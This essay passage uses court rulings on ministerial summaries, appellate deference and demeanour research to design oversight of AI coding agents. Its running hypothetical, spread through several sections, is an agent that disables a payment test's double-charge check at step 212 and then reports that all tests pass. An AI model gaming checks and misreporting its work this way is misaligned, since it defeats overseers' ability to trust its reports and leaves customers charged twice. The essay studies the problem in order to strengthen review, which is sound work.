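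Three appeal judges agreed. They stressed that McQueen's liberty was at stake, that he would have no second chance to explain or add to his case, and that his letters were "an exercise in persuasion" by someone with the odds already against him. The officials had chosen what to include and rearranged it to fit a government template. Asked about his risk of reoffending, McQueen had written by hand that "nothing in this world is more important than raising our children". The judges thought a reader might form quite a different impression from seeing those words in his own handwriting, under that question, and from reading the family's repeated pleas throughout the file.

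All seven judges of the High Court of Australia disagreed, five in a joint judgment and two in separate reasons. They started from the text of the law, which required the minister to consider the representations but did not specify how. The minister could read them all, or read only a departmental summary, provided that it was accurate and contained "a full account of the essential content". The joint judgment relied on an English judge's observation that departments outlast ministers, so a minister draws on the knowledge of a whole institution.

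The joint judgment also exposed a difficulty in the opposing view. The appeal judges had accepted that the minister didn't have to read every word and could give some documents less attention than others, but they never made clear how much reading would have been enough. Anyone who says an overseer must look at an AI agent's trajectory has to answer the same question, because even an overseer who only scrolls through the log has looked at it.

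The High Court of Australia rejected the complaint that this summary failed to convey the "full sense and content" of the letters, because every summary leaves things out. McQueen had not identified any representation that the officials had misdescribed or omitted. His examples concerned handwriting, vivid language and details of family life, which the judges considered elaboration rather than essential content. Justices Jagot and Beech-Jones added that a challenger has to identify a matter so important that, without it, the minister could not be said to have considered the representations at all.

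This last point explains much of the disagreement. The first judge had expected the minister to show that the summary was good, but Jagot and Beech-Jones thought it was up to McQueen to show that it was bad. McQueen was well placed to try, because he and his family had written many of the originals and his lawyers could compare them with the summary line by line.

The High Court of Australia had no doubt that reading the originals could leave a different impression, but held that a different impression does not make a decision unlawful. It did not consider whether the minister was right to refuse. The case therefore supports the lawfulness of deciding from 28 pages, but it is little evidence of whether a minister who read all 213 would have decided the same way. The arrangement was also weak because the only draft reasons mentioned in the judgment argued for refusal, whereas the Kansas City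 agencies' lawyers had asked for an analysis that set out both sides.

Summarising mainly deprived McQueen of persuasive force. That hurt him, but a similar loss might help someone overseeing an AI agent. An agent's prose can also persuade, which is why the AI judge in Claude Code never sees it. An overseer may judge a run more accurately from a summary that reports what the agent did and omits its assurances that all is well.

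### What the page references did

Both lower courts emphasized that the submission did not tell the minister in McQueen to read the originals. But the High Court of Australia noted that the officials had attached all the material and given page references for particular representations. It inferred that they did this so the minister could check the originals if he wished.

Under *Carrascalao*, a minister given references like these has a small duty to consider whether to follow them. Nobody argued that the minister in McQueen's case had entirely failed to do that. In Jagot and Beech-Jones's view, a failure to consider opening the attachments would not by itself invalidate the decision.

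The page references therefore supported the summary, but it would have been valid without them. Treating references as optional is defensible in a case where nobody could find an error, but it seems too relaxed as a guide to designing oversight, because references take little effort to provide and let an overseer test a doubtful line. However, the minister apparently tested none, and references contribute to the check only if someone opens them.

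### A briefing of 1,660 pages

Two years later, the same court heard a case about a decision-maker who had received an enormous record. *Mpwerempwer Aboriginal Corporation RNTBC v Minister for Territory Families and Urban Housing* (2026), which the High Court of Australia decided on 5 August, concerned Singleton Station, a remote cattle property in the Northern Territory. Fortune Agribusiness wanted to grow fruit there and applied to pump up to 40 billion litres of groundwater a year for 30 years. Officials called this possibly the largest application to take water from a single source in Australia. The corporation that brought the case represents the Aboriginal people who hold native title over the land.

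A licence for more than ten years needed "special circumstances". Until September 2021, a minister gave an opinion on whether they existed, and an official called the Controller of Water Resources then decided on the licence. The environment minister gave a favourable opinion in February 2021, and the Controller granted the licence in April. Opponents asked for a review. During the review, the territory's parliament changed the law so that whoever decided on the licence also had to be satisfied about the special circumstances. The review went to another minister, acting as the environment minister's delegate, so she had to decide whether those circumstances existed.

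No one told her. An advisory panel, apparently unaware of the change, reported in October 2021 and mentioned special circumstances only as history under the old law. On the afternoon of Friday 12 November, officials sent the minister two briefings totalling more than 1,660 pages with attachments. They included extracts from the Water Act but not the section containing the test, and neither briefing used the phrase "special circumstances" in its body. On Monday 15 November she granted the licence for 30 years.

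At two minutes a page, the file would have taken about 55 hours to read. The judges noted how quickly she had decided but didn't base their ruling on it, and nobody established how much she had read. They looked instead at her published reasons, the panel's report and the briefings, and found no sign that she had considered whether special circumstances justified 30 years. Chief Justice Gageler concluded that everyone had "simply overlooked" the requirement. She had no power to grant the licence without answering that question, so the High Court of Australia quashed it.

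The minister's lawyers argued that she had accepted the panel's conclusions, and the panel had called a term of more than ten years "appropriate" for such a large project. Four of the judges replied that the panel had not answered the statutory question either, and that in any case a general endorsement of its work was "no substitute" for making the assessment herself. A lower court had described the same file as full of references to the need for special circumstances. Justice Jagot found that description unsustainable because no document stated that the minister had to decide the point.

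Reading more would therefore not have helped much, because the file never stated the question the minister had to decide. Jagot said she would have expected the briefing to explain the test and to make a recommendation on whether the minister could be satisfied that special circumstances existed, and what they were. She would then have expected a record of the minister's conclusion. All of that could fit on a page or two.

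The judgment does not rule out deciding on a summary. The corporation also complained that the minister had not engaged with an anthropologist's report on how pumping might damage places of cultural importance. The High Court of Australia rejected this complaint because the minister's reasons summarised what the panel had concluded about cultural values, including that it could not assess the anthropologist's findings, and the Water Act did not require her to go further.

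The licence was also struck down on a separate ground, which resembles the 1938 *Morgan* decision. Officials had shown Fortune a new condition that made the company responsible for commissioning a study of the cultural harm, and gave it two days to respond. They never showed the condition to the corporation, which would have objected to giving Fortune that responsibility.

### The conditions, applied to the payment test

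These cases are about public officials exercising legal powers, so applying them to an AI agent is an inference. But the judges' conditions can still be applied to the developer at the online shop, whose agent switched off the check for double charging at step 212 of 400 and then reported that all tests passed.

A summary should begin with the question the overseer has to answer. The minister in *Mpwerempwer* had 1,660 pages and no statement of her own. The developer needs to know whether the shop still charges some customers twice. A summary of whether the tests pass could run to fifty pages without answering that.

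Under *Peko-Wallsend*, the summary must also contain every fact that could change the answer. In this run, the essential facts are that the agent's repairs failed and that it then disabled the check and never restored it. The summary "Updated the payment test" would fall short under *McQueen*, which requires a summary to be accurate and to give the essential content in full.

Some material is better copied than described. Chief Justice Black gave photographs as an example, and an edit to a test file is similar. The edit may be only a few lines long, and a programmer will understand at once what those lines do, whereas a description depends on the summariser understanding them. The summary should quote the edit and link to step 212 so that the developer can see what came before.

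Under the 1938 *Morgan* decision, it also matters who writes the summary. The Bureau of Animal Industry wanted a particular outcome, wrote the findings, and kept them from the people who could have corrected them. An agent's summary of its own run has much the same defect. The equivalent in *McQueen* would have been letting McQueen write the minister's briefing about himself. A summary by a separate model would be better, though that model lacks the long experience that judges credit to a government department.

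The developer also has to reach a view and answer for it. Under the *Peko-Wallsend* rule, the developer could not defend the approval by saying that the summary never mentioned the edit. Once the omission was discovered, the approval would lapse and the developer would have to review the run again.

The weak point is that someone has to discover the omission. The judges could enforce their conditions because someone outside the department had the knowledge and motive to find the gap. McQueen knew what his letters contained, and the corporation's lawyers knew what the Water Act required. At the online shop, that person might be a customer who notices two charges on a card statement. The judges had no figures on how often departmental summaries leave out a decisive fact. Legal correction is also slow. The groundwater licence in *Mpwerempwer* stood for almost five years before the High Court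 of Australia quashed it. If the shop's payment system had been approved in the same way, it would have double charged customers all that time.

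## The case for one body seeing everything and another checking

Appeal courts correct trial judges without hearing the witnesses again, and often without reading all the evidence. They can do this because a trial judge has already gone through the whole case and written down what happened. Under the third view of agent oversight, one party would likewise read the full trajectory of a long run and make findings, and the final approver would review those findings instead of the run.

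The approver then needs a standard of review for overruling those findings. The standard must allow some overruling, since otherwise the approval is only a formality, but not overruling on a hunch, which would make the full reading pointless.

### Three standards on one set of facts

Suppose an employer dismisses a worker who has been late ten times and has just joined a union. A manager has made an angry remark about the union. Someone hears all the evidence and finds that the union was the real reason for the dismissal, and the employer asks a court to overturn that finding.

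Under de novo review, the court owes the finding nothing. Judges who think lateness slightly more likely decide for the employer.

US appeal courts review a trial judge's findings of fact under the clear error standard. Under that standard, the same judges would have to let the finding stand, because they may overturn it only if the entire evidence leaves them with a "definite and firm conviction that a mistake has been committed". Records showing that the manager had dismissed every other worker with ten late arrivals, union member or not, might be enough.

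Courts review the findings of many US government agencies under the substantial evidence standard, which is even more deferential. Judges must uphold a finding if a reasonable person could have reached it on the record. Even judges who feel sure that lateness was the reason must uphold the finding if the manager's remark could reasonably have persuaded someone else. They could overturn it if the file contained no such remark and no other sign of hostility.

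So de novo and clear error review both depend on what the reviewing judges themselves believe, but they differ in how sure the judges must be. Substantial evidence review depends on what another reader could reasonably believe. English appeal judges use a test similar to substantial evidence for some complaints. In *Volpi and Another v Volpi* (2022), they held that they can set aside a judgment for failing to weigh the evidence in a balanced way only if its conclusion was "rationally insupportable".

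### Why a second reader should hold back

In 1975 Bessemer City, North Carolina, was hiring a recreation director, and a committee of four men and one woman interviewed eight applicants. The men chose Donald Kincaid, a 24-year-old with a new degree in physical education. The woman, Auddie Boone, voted for a 39-year-old schoolteacher named Anderson, who later sued for sex discrimination. After a two-day trial, the judge found that Anderson was better qualified and that the committee had seriously asked only her how her spouse felt about the job. An appeals court read the same record, decided that the job was mainly about athletics, and reversed the ruling.

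In *Anderson v. Bessemer City* (1985, reproduced by FindLaw), the U.S. Supreme Court restored the trial judge's decision. Justice White found both views of the job plausible and would have upheld either one if a trial judge had chosen it. The appeal court therefore had no grounds to replace the trial judge's view with its own.

One of White's reasons concerned demeanour. Boone had testified that she made a "comment" to Kincaid about his new wife's reaction to the job. The appeal court took this as proof that Kincaid had faced the same question as Anderson, but the trial judge thought Boone had been joking. White said Boone's tone of voice might have settled which reading was right.

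His other reasons would hold even if every witness had testified in writing. Trial judges spend most of their time finding facts and become good at it. Repeating that work on appeal would probably add very little accuracy and take a huge amount of judges' time. The parties have also focused on persuading one judge, and White thought it too much to make them persuade three more. He therefore applied the clear error standard even to findings based wholly on documents. Justice Blackmun agreed with the result but would not join that part, because the case did not raise the question.

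Australian law gives less deference to trial findings based on documents. *Is the judge sovereign in fact?* (2006) concludes that nothing formally stops an Australian appeal court from reversing a finding that doesn't rest significantly on demeanour. The disagreement matters for AI agents because their trajectories consist entirely of documents.

The best argument for an appeal court deferring to the trial judge on documents comes from *Fage v Chobani* (2014, available on WIPO Lex), an English dispute over whether yoghurt made outside Greece could be sold as "Greek yoghurt". The trial judge had heard seven days of evidence. Lord Justice Lewison wrote that a trial judge considers "the whole of the sea of evidence", while an appeal court "will only be island hopping".

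On this argument, the first reader's advantage is having seen all the evidence, which matters as much when the evidence is a log as when it is a witness's testimony. The first reader therefore deserves deference mainly on what the other reader hasn't seen. A developer who has read only six of a run's 400 steps has good reason to defer on anything that depends on the other 394, but little reason to defer on those six, and a developer who has read all 400 has no reason to defer to someone else who did the same.

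### What skid marks can overturn

A reviewer who has seen little of the record can still be right to overrule someone who saw all of it. In 1992 Barbara Fox was riding a horse in New South Wales when it collided with Megan Percy's van. Each woman said she had been on her correct side of the road. The trial judge heard both women over four days in 1999 and believed Fox. But a police officer had sketched ten metres of skid marks running straight back from the van, all on Percy's correct side, and the judge accepted the sketch as accurate. An appeal court reversed his decision by two votes to one.

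The High Court of Australia upheld the reversal. In *Fox v Percy*, Gleeson, Gummow and Kirby (2003) acknowledged that appeal judges typically don't read all the evidence and can't fully share the "feeling" of a trial. But they held that appeal judges must overturn a finding if incontrovertible facts show it to be wrong, even if the trial judge based it on a witness's credibility. A retrial would have been futile because the next judge would have had the same skid mark evidence.

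The payment test can produce the same kind of evidence. If the developer restores the original test, runs it and sees two charges, a finding that the agent fixed the fault is wrong, however carefully the first reader studied the run.

### A magistrate hears and a judge decides

*United States v. Raddatz* (1980) arose from a dispute in which no such evidence existed. In August 1976 police found Raddatz beside a man bleeding from the head. He told them he had brought a gun to a fight over a family matter. In November he told federal agents he had seized the gun from the other man, and in January that he had got it from his half-brother. He had felony convictions, so receiving a gun was a federal crime. Before trial he asked the court to exclude his statements, saying the agents had promised to have the charge dismissed if he cooperated. The agents denied it.

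The district judge sent the dispute to a magistrate, a judicial officer appointed by district judges to assist them. The magistrate heard the testimony, found the agents "more credible", and recommended admitting the statements. The Federal Magistrates Act required the judge to make a "de novo determination" of any finding a party objected to. The judge considered the transcript and the recommendation, heard from the lawyers but not the witnesses, and adopted the magistrate's view. Raddatz was convicted and sentenced to six months in prison, followed by probation.

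Raddatz relied on *Morgan*'s statement that "the one who decides must hear". The U.S. Supreme Court ruled against him five to four. Chief Justice Burger pointed out that Congress had written "determination" and not "hearing". The original Senate bill would have made judges "hear de novo" the disputed parts, but a committee removed those words. Rehearing witnesses whenever someone objected would also have defeated the law's purpose of relieving congested courts.

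Burger then considered whether the procedure was fair under the Constitution. He thought less was at stake in a hearing on whether to admit evidence than in a trial on guilt, and he noted that the boards of government agencies commonly decide without hearing the witnesses. The judge also kept full control and could have rejected the magistrate's findings or called the witnesses.

Blackmun, who joined the majority, argued more simply that one neutral person had heard the witnesses and a second, whom he called a "backup", had then checked the result on paper. Striking down the procedure would have removed the second person's review without improving the original hearing.

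Justice Stewart wrote in dissent that the transcript contained two irreconcilable and equally plausible stories, and no evidence more trustworthy than people's recollections. He argued that a judge who had not watched the witnesses could choose between the stories only by giving special weight to the magistrate's opinion, which a de novo determination does not allow. In a separate dissent, Justice Marshall said that the judge could either accept the magistrate's findings blindly or "flip a coin".

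Stewart was right that the judge had deferred. Blackmun's argument still holds, because a second reader who mostly defers can catch a finding that the transcript contradicts. But if a developer relies on someone else's reading of an agent's run, the approval note should say so, and shouldn't claim that the developer reviewed the run.

### How a footnote became a rule

In footnote 7 of *Raddatz*, the majority considered what would happen if a judge read the transcript and doubted the magistrate's view of who was truthful, which had not happened in that case. The majority thought a judge was unlikely to reject such a finding without hearing the witnesses, and warned that doing so "could well give rise to serious questions", which it left unanswered.

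Marshall saw a contradiction in the majority's insistence that the judge had made the ultimate decision. He reasoned that a judge who can't tell from a transcript that the magistrate was wrong can't tell that the magistrate was right either, except by deferring.

Lower courts turned the footnote into a rule. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeal court for the western states, had already held in *United States v. Bergera* (1975) that a judge who rejects a magistrate's recommendation must hear the evidence. In *United States v. Ridgway* (2002), it reread that holding in light of *Raddatz* and based it on the defendant's constitutional right to a fair process. The magistrate in *Ridgway* had disbelieved a drug enforcement agent, but the district judge decided from the written record that the agent had explained the inconsistencies in his testimony. The appeal court set that ruling aside. The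 Ninth Circuit (2011) later held that defendants don't have to ask for the new hearing.

*Bergera* gives the rule a better basis than the footnote does. If the judge follows the magistrate or rehears the witnesses, at least one person who saw the witnesses supports the outcome. But if the judge overrules the magistrate from the written record, nobody who saw the witnesses supports the outcome, as happened when Brunell and McArdle were convicted.

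Judge Carlos Bea (2012), in *United States v. Thoms*, dealt with the same problem after the government had lost. An Alaska state trooper swore that he had smelled growing marijuana from the road, and a search turned up about 400 plants. The grower testified that he had taped the garage doors and installed two filtration systems. A magistrate heard ten witnesses over two days and recommended admitting the evidence. The district judge read the transcript and excluded the evidence, thinking it "virtually impossible" that the trooper could have smelled the plants from some 450 feet away, past trees and a house.

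The government has no constitutional right to due process, so in Bea the court used its power to supervise lower courts to impose a slightly weaker rule. The judge had to hear key witnesses, but not all ten, before rejecting the magistrate's view of the trooper, unless no reasonable factfinder could have believed the trooper. This exception closely resembles the substantial evidence standard. A judge may therefore accept a magistrate's finding without hearing the witnesses, but must show that the finding was unreasonable to reject it that way.

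### Approving and rejecting an agent's work

If overseers of AI agents adopted this rule unchanged, they could approve a run without opening the trajectory whenever the first reader had approved it, and would have to open it only to disagree. That would make wrongful approvals too easy, because an overseer could just agree with a careless first reader, and wrongful approvals are usually more harmful than wrongful rejections.

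American courts offer a model for adjusting the rule because they give the strongest protection to the person with the most to lose, who in a criminal case is the defendant. In the payment test, the customers have the most to lose, because they suffer if the developer wrongly approves the run. A rule that gives them the strongest protection might look like this.

| First reader's finding | If the approver agrees | If the approver disagrees |
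|---|---|---|
| The run is sound | Approve, after checking at least one fact that doesn't come from the first reader | Reject without reading further, at the cost of repeated work |
| The run is defective | Reject on the findings alone | Approve only after reading the disputed steps and anything that bears on them |

Approving a run that the first reader found defective requires the most reading, because it is closest to what the Court warned against in footnote 7 of *Raddatz*. The extra check on runs that both readers think sound departs from *Raddatz*. Most runs will probably be of this kind, so the check has to take little work, and rerunning an original test usually takes less work than reading the trajectory again.

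### Two readers for 400 steps

Suppose a colleague of the developer, or a separate model, reads all 400 steps to find out whether the shop still charges some customers twice. This first reader reports that every repair before step 212 failed, that the edit at step 212 disabled the check for a second charge, and that no later step restored the check or fixed the code. The reader quotes the edit in the report and recommends rejection.

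The developer can open step 212 and read the edit in a minute, so there is no reason to defer to the first reader about it. The finding that something did not happen in the remaining 188 steps is harder to check, because no single step can prove it. The developer could read all 188, trust the first reader, or compare the finished files with the originals.

So the developer should set the standard of review separately for each finding. It can judge afresh anything the first reader quotes. It should defer to findings that depend on having read everything, and clear error is a sensible standard for those because it still lets the developer act on strong contrary evidence.

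A less careful first reader might report that the agent "adjusted the payment test", that all tests now pass, and that the developer should approve. Nothing in that report would give the developer a firm conviction that it was mistaken, so the developer would also approve, and the shop would keep charging some customers twice.

### When the first reader is wrong

The main weakness of the third view is that it relies on the first reader's judgment, and someone who has seen everything may still have paid attention to the wrong things. Lawyers Weekly's *When should an appellate court disbelieve witnesses it never saw* describes an Australian trial judge who called one witness honest and praised another's "absolute and transparent honesty". The appeal judges found that he had relied on outward demeanour alone. In his reasons, he did not try to reconcile the testimony with visa applications, a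 tax office interview and a business website.

A deferential standard can protect such findings. Zobrosky, in a note in the *Indiana Law Journal*, objected that under *Anderson* an appeal court could uphold any "plausible" finding, even one that failed to protect constitutional rights as fully as possible. In *Anderson* itself, Justice Powell feared that overburdened appeal courts would apply the clear error standard as a formula and skip the laborious review that some cases need. An approver with hundreds of agent runs to review would be tempted to do the same.

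Suppose, for illustration, that 50 of 1,000 runs contain a serious defect and the first reader catches 40 of them. An approver who always defers to the first reader will approve the other ten. Rereading a random tenth of the 960 runs that the first reader passed would take 96 full readings and, on average, include only one of those ten. Random rereading therefore prevents few bad approvals, but it helps the approver estimate how often the first reader misses a defect, and so how much to defer to the first reader. For AI first readers, experiments can supply part of that estimate.

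Defenders of two-level review can reply that ten bad approvals are far fewer than the 50 an approver might let through if it relied on self-reports that all sounded reassuring. They can also require the first reader to show the basis for each finding, as Lewison expected of trial judges. When reviewing a coding agent, the first reader could list every edit to a test and every failure the agent left unresolved, with links to the steps. The Australian judge's mistake was discovered partly because his reasons left out the documents that contradicted him.

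Someone also has to challenge the findings. Under the Federal Magistrates Act, the parties' objections determine which findings the judge must reconsider. For an agent's run, the developer could give another model the trajectory and the first reader's report and ask it to object to anything doubtful. The developer would then read only the disputed steps. But if both the first reader and the objecting model overlook the edit at step 212, the developer won't read that step.

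## Whether people detect lies better live, on video or from a transcript

Courts that insist on first-hand observation usually claim that a judge who watches a witness can detect lies better than one who reads the same words. The European Court of Human Rights relied on this claim in *Brunell and McArdle*, and Justice White gave it as one of his reasons for deferring to trial judges in *Anderson*. Psychologists have been testing it since the 1920s, and most of their evidence is against it.

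### How a lie-detection experiment works

In *Why Do Lie Catchers Fail* (2011), Maria Hartwig and Charles Bond describe the standard procedure for studying lie detection. Researchers ask some people, usually students, to make true or false statements, for example about their opinions or an event they witnessed. Other people, who don't know the speakers and can't check the facts, then judge whether each statement is true. The researchers know which statements were lies, so they can count the correct answers.

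In lie-detection studies, usually half the statements are lies. Someone who guessed would be right about 50% of the time, and so would someone who believed every statement, because they would get all the truths right and all the lies wrong. Researchers therefore look at accuracy on truths and on lies separately, as well as the average. To compare formats, they show some people a video of the statements and give others only the sound or a transcript.

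*Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) pooled results from 206 documents, in which 24,483 people judged whether statements were true or lies. The statements typically lasted a little under a minute. People were right 54% of the time on average. They recognised 61% of truths but only 47% of lies, because people tend to believe what others tell them.

A judge would learn very little from a verdict of that quality. Suppose the judge thinks a witness is equally likely to be lying or honest, then hears that a typical participant called the witness a liar. Participants judge 47% of lies and 39% of truths to be lies, so the probability that the witness is lying rises from 50% to 47/(47 + 39), or about 55%.

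There doesn't seem to be a minority of people who are especially good at detecting lies. *Would you believe it?* (Leggatt, 2022), a lecture by a UK Supreme Court justice, describes a later analysis by Bond and DePaulo of 88 studies that reported their best and worst performers. Their scores differed by an average of 44.4 percentage points, and luck alone would have produced a difference of 44.2. Police officers, psychiatrists and judges did no better than anyone else.

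### Taking away the picture or the sound

People who watched silent video were right 50.5% of the time, barely better than guessing, compared with 53% for sound alone and 54% for video with sound. These figures come from different studies with different lies, so Bond and DePaulo also looked at 50 experiments that compared formats directly. People were less accurate with silent video than with sound alone, video with sound, or transcripts. Accuracy did not differ significantly among the other three formats.

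The most useful of these comparisons for the debate about immediacy is between audio alone and audio with video, which researchers had made 47 times. Adding video improved accuracy by 0.056 standard deviations, with a margin of error of 0.057. The true benefit of seeing the speaker is therefore probably between zero and 0.1 standard deviations, and social psychologists describe even an effect of 0.2 as small.

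The evidence on transcripts is weaker. Bond and DePaulo found no difference between reading a transcript and watching silent video, but they had only ten direct comparisons, compared with 47 for sound with and without a picture. They also give no overall percentage for people who read transcripts.

Most participants watched recordings, whereas a judge is in the same room as the witness. In 11 studies, researchers compared people who talked to the speaker with people who only observed. Those who talked to the speaker were slightly better at telling truths from lies, but the difference could be due to chance.

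### The same statements in three formats

Bogaard, Fieweger and Meijer (2026) ran a direct comparison in *I Told You So!*. They used videos of 14 people who each described one real bad experience and one invented one, such as an accident or a crime. The research assistants knew the speakers, so they could verify which story was true. Statements were about 95 seconds and about 250 words long.

The researchers recruited 246 participants and randomly gave each of them video with sound, sound alone, or transcripts. Each participant judged eight statements, four of them true, each by a different speaker. They rated each statement's credibility from 1 to 10 and then labeled it "truthful" or "deceptive".

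The researchers expected people who watched the videos to do worst, because the picture might distract them from the words. Viewers did score lowest, but only slightly. They recognised 58% of truths and 37% of lies, compared with 59% and 39% for readers and 61% and 39% for listeners. Averaging truths and lies gives about 47% for video, 49% for transcripts and 50% for sound. The p-value was .637, which means that if format made no difference, gaps at least this large would appear in about 64% of such experiments. Participants also rated lies and truths about equally credible, with averages of 6.05 and 5.95.

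Format may still matter. Participants made only about 650 judgements in each format, so by a rough calculation the true gap could be anything from seven points in favour of transcripts to four points in favour of video. Participants had also read definitions of 17 verbal cues before they started, which may have led those watching video to concentrate on the words more than they normally would.

*Video killed the radio star?* (Evanoff, Porter and Black, 2014) used far more serious lies. The researchers collected 20 televised appeals by people with a missing relative. Overwhelming evidence later showed that ten of these people had murdered the relative. The researchers cut the appeals to about 17 seconds each and gave them to 231 Canadian students in one of four formats. Average accuracy was 52.5%, and again it did not differ reliably between formats (p = .44).

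| Format | Bond and DePaulo, pooled studies | Evanoff and colleagues, appeals for relatives | Bogaard and colleagues, bad experiences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript | – | 54.1% | 49.1% |
| Sound only | 53.0% | 52.8% | 50.0% |
| Silent video | 50.5% | 52.0% | – |
| Video with sound | 54.0% | 51.2% | 47.4% |

The students who read the appeals were more trusting than the others. They believed about 12 of the 20 speakers, while the other groups believed about 10, so they recognised 63% of the honest relatives but only 45% of the killers. Two formats can therefore produce the same average accuracy but different mistakes, which matters to a court that worries more about convicting the innocent than about acquitting the guilty. It isn't clear that transcripts generally make people more trusting, because in the five direct comparisons Bond and DePaulo found, readers were less trusting than people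 who watched with sound.

Other researchers have found differences in accuracy, but in conflicting directions. Bogaard and colleagues cite an experiment by Bradford, Goodman-Delahunty and Brooks (2013) with true and false confessions, in which people who had both picture and sound did worst. Evanoff and colleagues cite an experiment with criminal suspects' statements, in which listeners did best and readers did worst. Leggatt describes a study by Leach and colleagues (2016) in Canada, the UK and the Netherlands, in which people judged women slightly more accurately when the women wore a niqab, a veil that covers the face except for the eyes. Other psychologists have criticised the study's methods, so it is safer to conclude only that the veil did not make people less accurate.

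### What liars give away

Demeanour helps so little mainly because liars and honest people behave alike. In *Cues to deception* (2003), DePaulo and colleagues combined 1,338 estimates of how 158 possible signs of lying relate to actual lying. Liars were somewhat less forthcoming and more tense, and told less compelling stories. But nearly three-quarters of the signs had no relationship to lying, and most of the others had a weak one.

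Popular beliefs about liars are often wrong. The correlation between lying and avoiding eye contact is close to zero, but in a survey of almost 5,000 people in 75 countries that Leggatt cites, nearly two-thirds said that liars won't look you in the eye. Even the signs that do seem to work may be weaker than reported. *Lessons From Pinocchio* uses simulations to argue that small studies and selective publication have greatly inflated many of the effects.

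There may still be more information in people's behaviour than observers manage to use. Hartwig and Bond (2014), in *Lie Detection from Multiple Cues*, pooled 144 samples in which researchers had scored several behaviours for each statement and used a formula to predict which statements were lies. They estimated that the predictions would have a correlation of r = 0.42 with actual lying if someone applied the formulas to new statements. With equal numbers of truths and lies, that correlation implies a gap between the average scores of truths and lies of

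d = 2r / √(1 − r²) ≈ 0.93 standard deviations.

If the scores follow a bell curve, a cutoff halfway between the two averages classifies about 68% of the statements correctly. This share is Φ(d/2), where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve below x.

A judge can't easily reach 68%, because the formulas require many similar statements that the researchers already know to be true or false. Lies were just as predictable when researchers relied more on what people said and less on how they looked, so the figure isn't a reason to see the witness.

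People also differ greatly in how honest they seem, and this has little to do with whether they are telling the truth. Leggatt describes experiments in which the psychologist Tim Levine chose recordings of honest-looking and dishonest-looking people. Observers were usually right 70% to 80% of the time when speakers' demeanour matched whether they were telling the truth, but were right only 30% to 40% of the time when it did not. Experienced US government agents did worst with honest-looking liars, who fooled them 85% of the time.

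Levine's results suggest one reason the experiments on format disagree. Bogaard and colleagues used 14 speakers, and Evanoff and colleagues used 20. If several liars in such a small group happen to look honest, video will mislead people, but the same experiment with shiftier-looking liars could find that video helps. Many experiments also have too few participants. Evanoff and colleagues calculated that theirs had a statistical power of only 25%, so it would probably have missed a modest difference. The type of lie and the length of the statement vary between experiments too, and a short clip gives people less time to be distracted by a misleading face. Bond and DePaulo's pooled results are a better guide than any one of these experiments because they cover more than 4,000 speakers.

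### The legal case against demeanour

Wellborn (1991, *Demeanor*) was one of the first legal scholars to treat the courts' belief about demeanour as a scientific hypothesis. He concluded that ordinary people can't use demeanour effectively to decide whether to believe a witness, and that it may make their judgements worse. He thought transcripts were "probably superior to live testimony as a basis for credibility judgments" (quoted in Timony, 2000, *Demeanor Credibility*).

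Wellborn describes a 1924 experiment by William Marston that came closer to a real trial than most later ones. Two juries heard 12 witnesses in person, and two others read transcripts of the same testimony. The juries that heard the witnesses reached less accurate and less complete findings. A major reason was that both believed a liar who told an absurd story with extreme self-confidence. With only four juries, that one witness may explain much of the result.

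In a real trial, unlike in the typical experiment, there is other evidence, lawyers cross-examine the witnesses and may have coached them, and jurors discuss what they heard. Wellborn thought these conditions probably made demeanour less useful. Coaching, for example, can teach a liar to look honest. His guess is reasonable, but he acknowledged that all four conditions needed more research.

Leggatt polled about 200 people at the start of his lecture, and 85% said that a witness's demeanour may offer important information about honesty. He argued that this is a claim about human behaviour and not a rule of law, so it isn't true just because judges have believed it for centuries. In *R v NS* (2012), Canada's Supreme Court held that a court may sometimes order a witness to remove her niqab, partly because seeing her face would help the court judge her credibility. Leggatt objected to restricting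 religious freedom because of an untested assumption, and said the same reasoning would disqualify blind people from serving as judges or jurors.

Leggatt relies heavily on the figure of 54%, which he describes as the accuracy of judging honesty from demeanour. But most participants also heard what the speakers said, so the figure measures how accurately people judge from words and demeanour together. The results for silent video and the tiny benefit of adding video to sound support his case better, because they make it hard to defend giving much weight to a witness's face.

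Timony, the chief administrative law judge at the US Federal Trade Commission, defended the use of demeanour with a scene from the film *My Cousin Vinny*. A sheriff accuses a young man of shooting a store clerk, and the man repeats the accusation in disbelief. In a transcript, he seems to be confessing. This is a good argument against relying on a transcript alone, and White made a similar point in *Anderson* about a remark that may have been a joke. But the argument concerns what a witness meant, not whether the witness was lying, and a sound recording would usually make the meaning clear.

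### Higher stakes and other uses of demeanour

Critics of the experiments argue that students who tell harmless lies have little reason to be nervous, whereas a witness who could go to prison might show more signs of lying. Hartwig and Bond tested this with 16 samples of highly motivated liars, most of whom were covering up crimes. The lies in these samples were no easier to predict from behaviour than those of people with nothing at stake.

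High stakes may make demeanour more misleading. Bond and DePaulo found that people with a strong reason to be believed looked less honest whether or not they were lying. In silent videos, participants believed 54% of speakers with no special motivation but only 47% of motivated speakers. Motivation had no effect on how honest people sounded. An innocent defendant who is afraid of being disbelieved might therefore do better with a judge who can't see them.

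Some evidence supports the critics. Evanoff and colleagues cite a study in which police officers who watched real interviews with suspects were right about 65% of the time, and an analysis that found 67% accuracy for police officers judging high-stakes lies. So courts shouldn't treat 54% as the most anyone can achieve. But these results don't show that the officers did better because they could see the suspects. Bogaard and colleagues, who cite the same study of police interviews, say that people who are better at spotting lies tend to rely more on what the speaker says than on body language.

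Denault and Patterson (2020), in *Justice and Nonverbal Communication in a Post-pandemic World*, accept that visible signs of lying are weak but still oppose replacing courtroom trials with video calls. They point out that faces and bodies serve other purposes in conversation. Gestures can clarify an ambiguous answer, and a lawyer watches a witness's reactions to decide what to ask next. They also worry that remote hearings dehumanize defendants and weaken the authority of the courts.

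These are good reasons to hold hearings in person, but they are not evidence that judges who see witnesses assess their honesty more accurately.

Denault and Patterson's other argument applies to anyone who judges honesty from text, because many verbal signs of lying are also weak and people hold mistaken beliefs about them too. Bogaard and colleagues asked participants about ten verbal signs that research has linked to lying or honesty, and as a group they recognised only two. Participants who knew more about such signs rated true statements slightly higher but were no better at spotting lies. A fluent story could still mislead a judge who switches to transcripts, although a witness's face no longer would.

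### Whether questioning helps

A judge who is present can also ask questions, which isn't possible with a recording or a transcript. The participants in Bond and DePaulo's studies who talked to the speaker gained little from it, but they had no training in catching liars. Suspicious questioning by untrained people can do harm. Wellborn cites research showing that observers are more likely to mistake honest answers for lies when the interviewer is suspicious. The questioning also puts honest people under stress, which makes them look dishonest. Psychologists call this the "Othello error", after the Shakespeare character who mistakes his innocent wife's distress for guilt.

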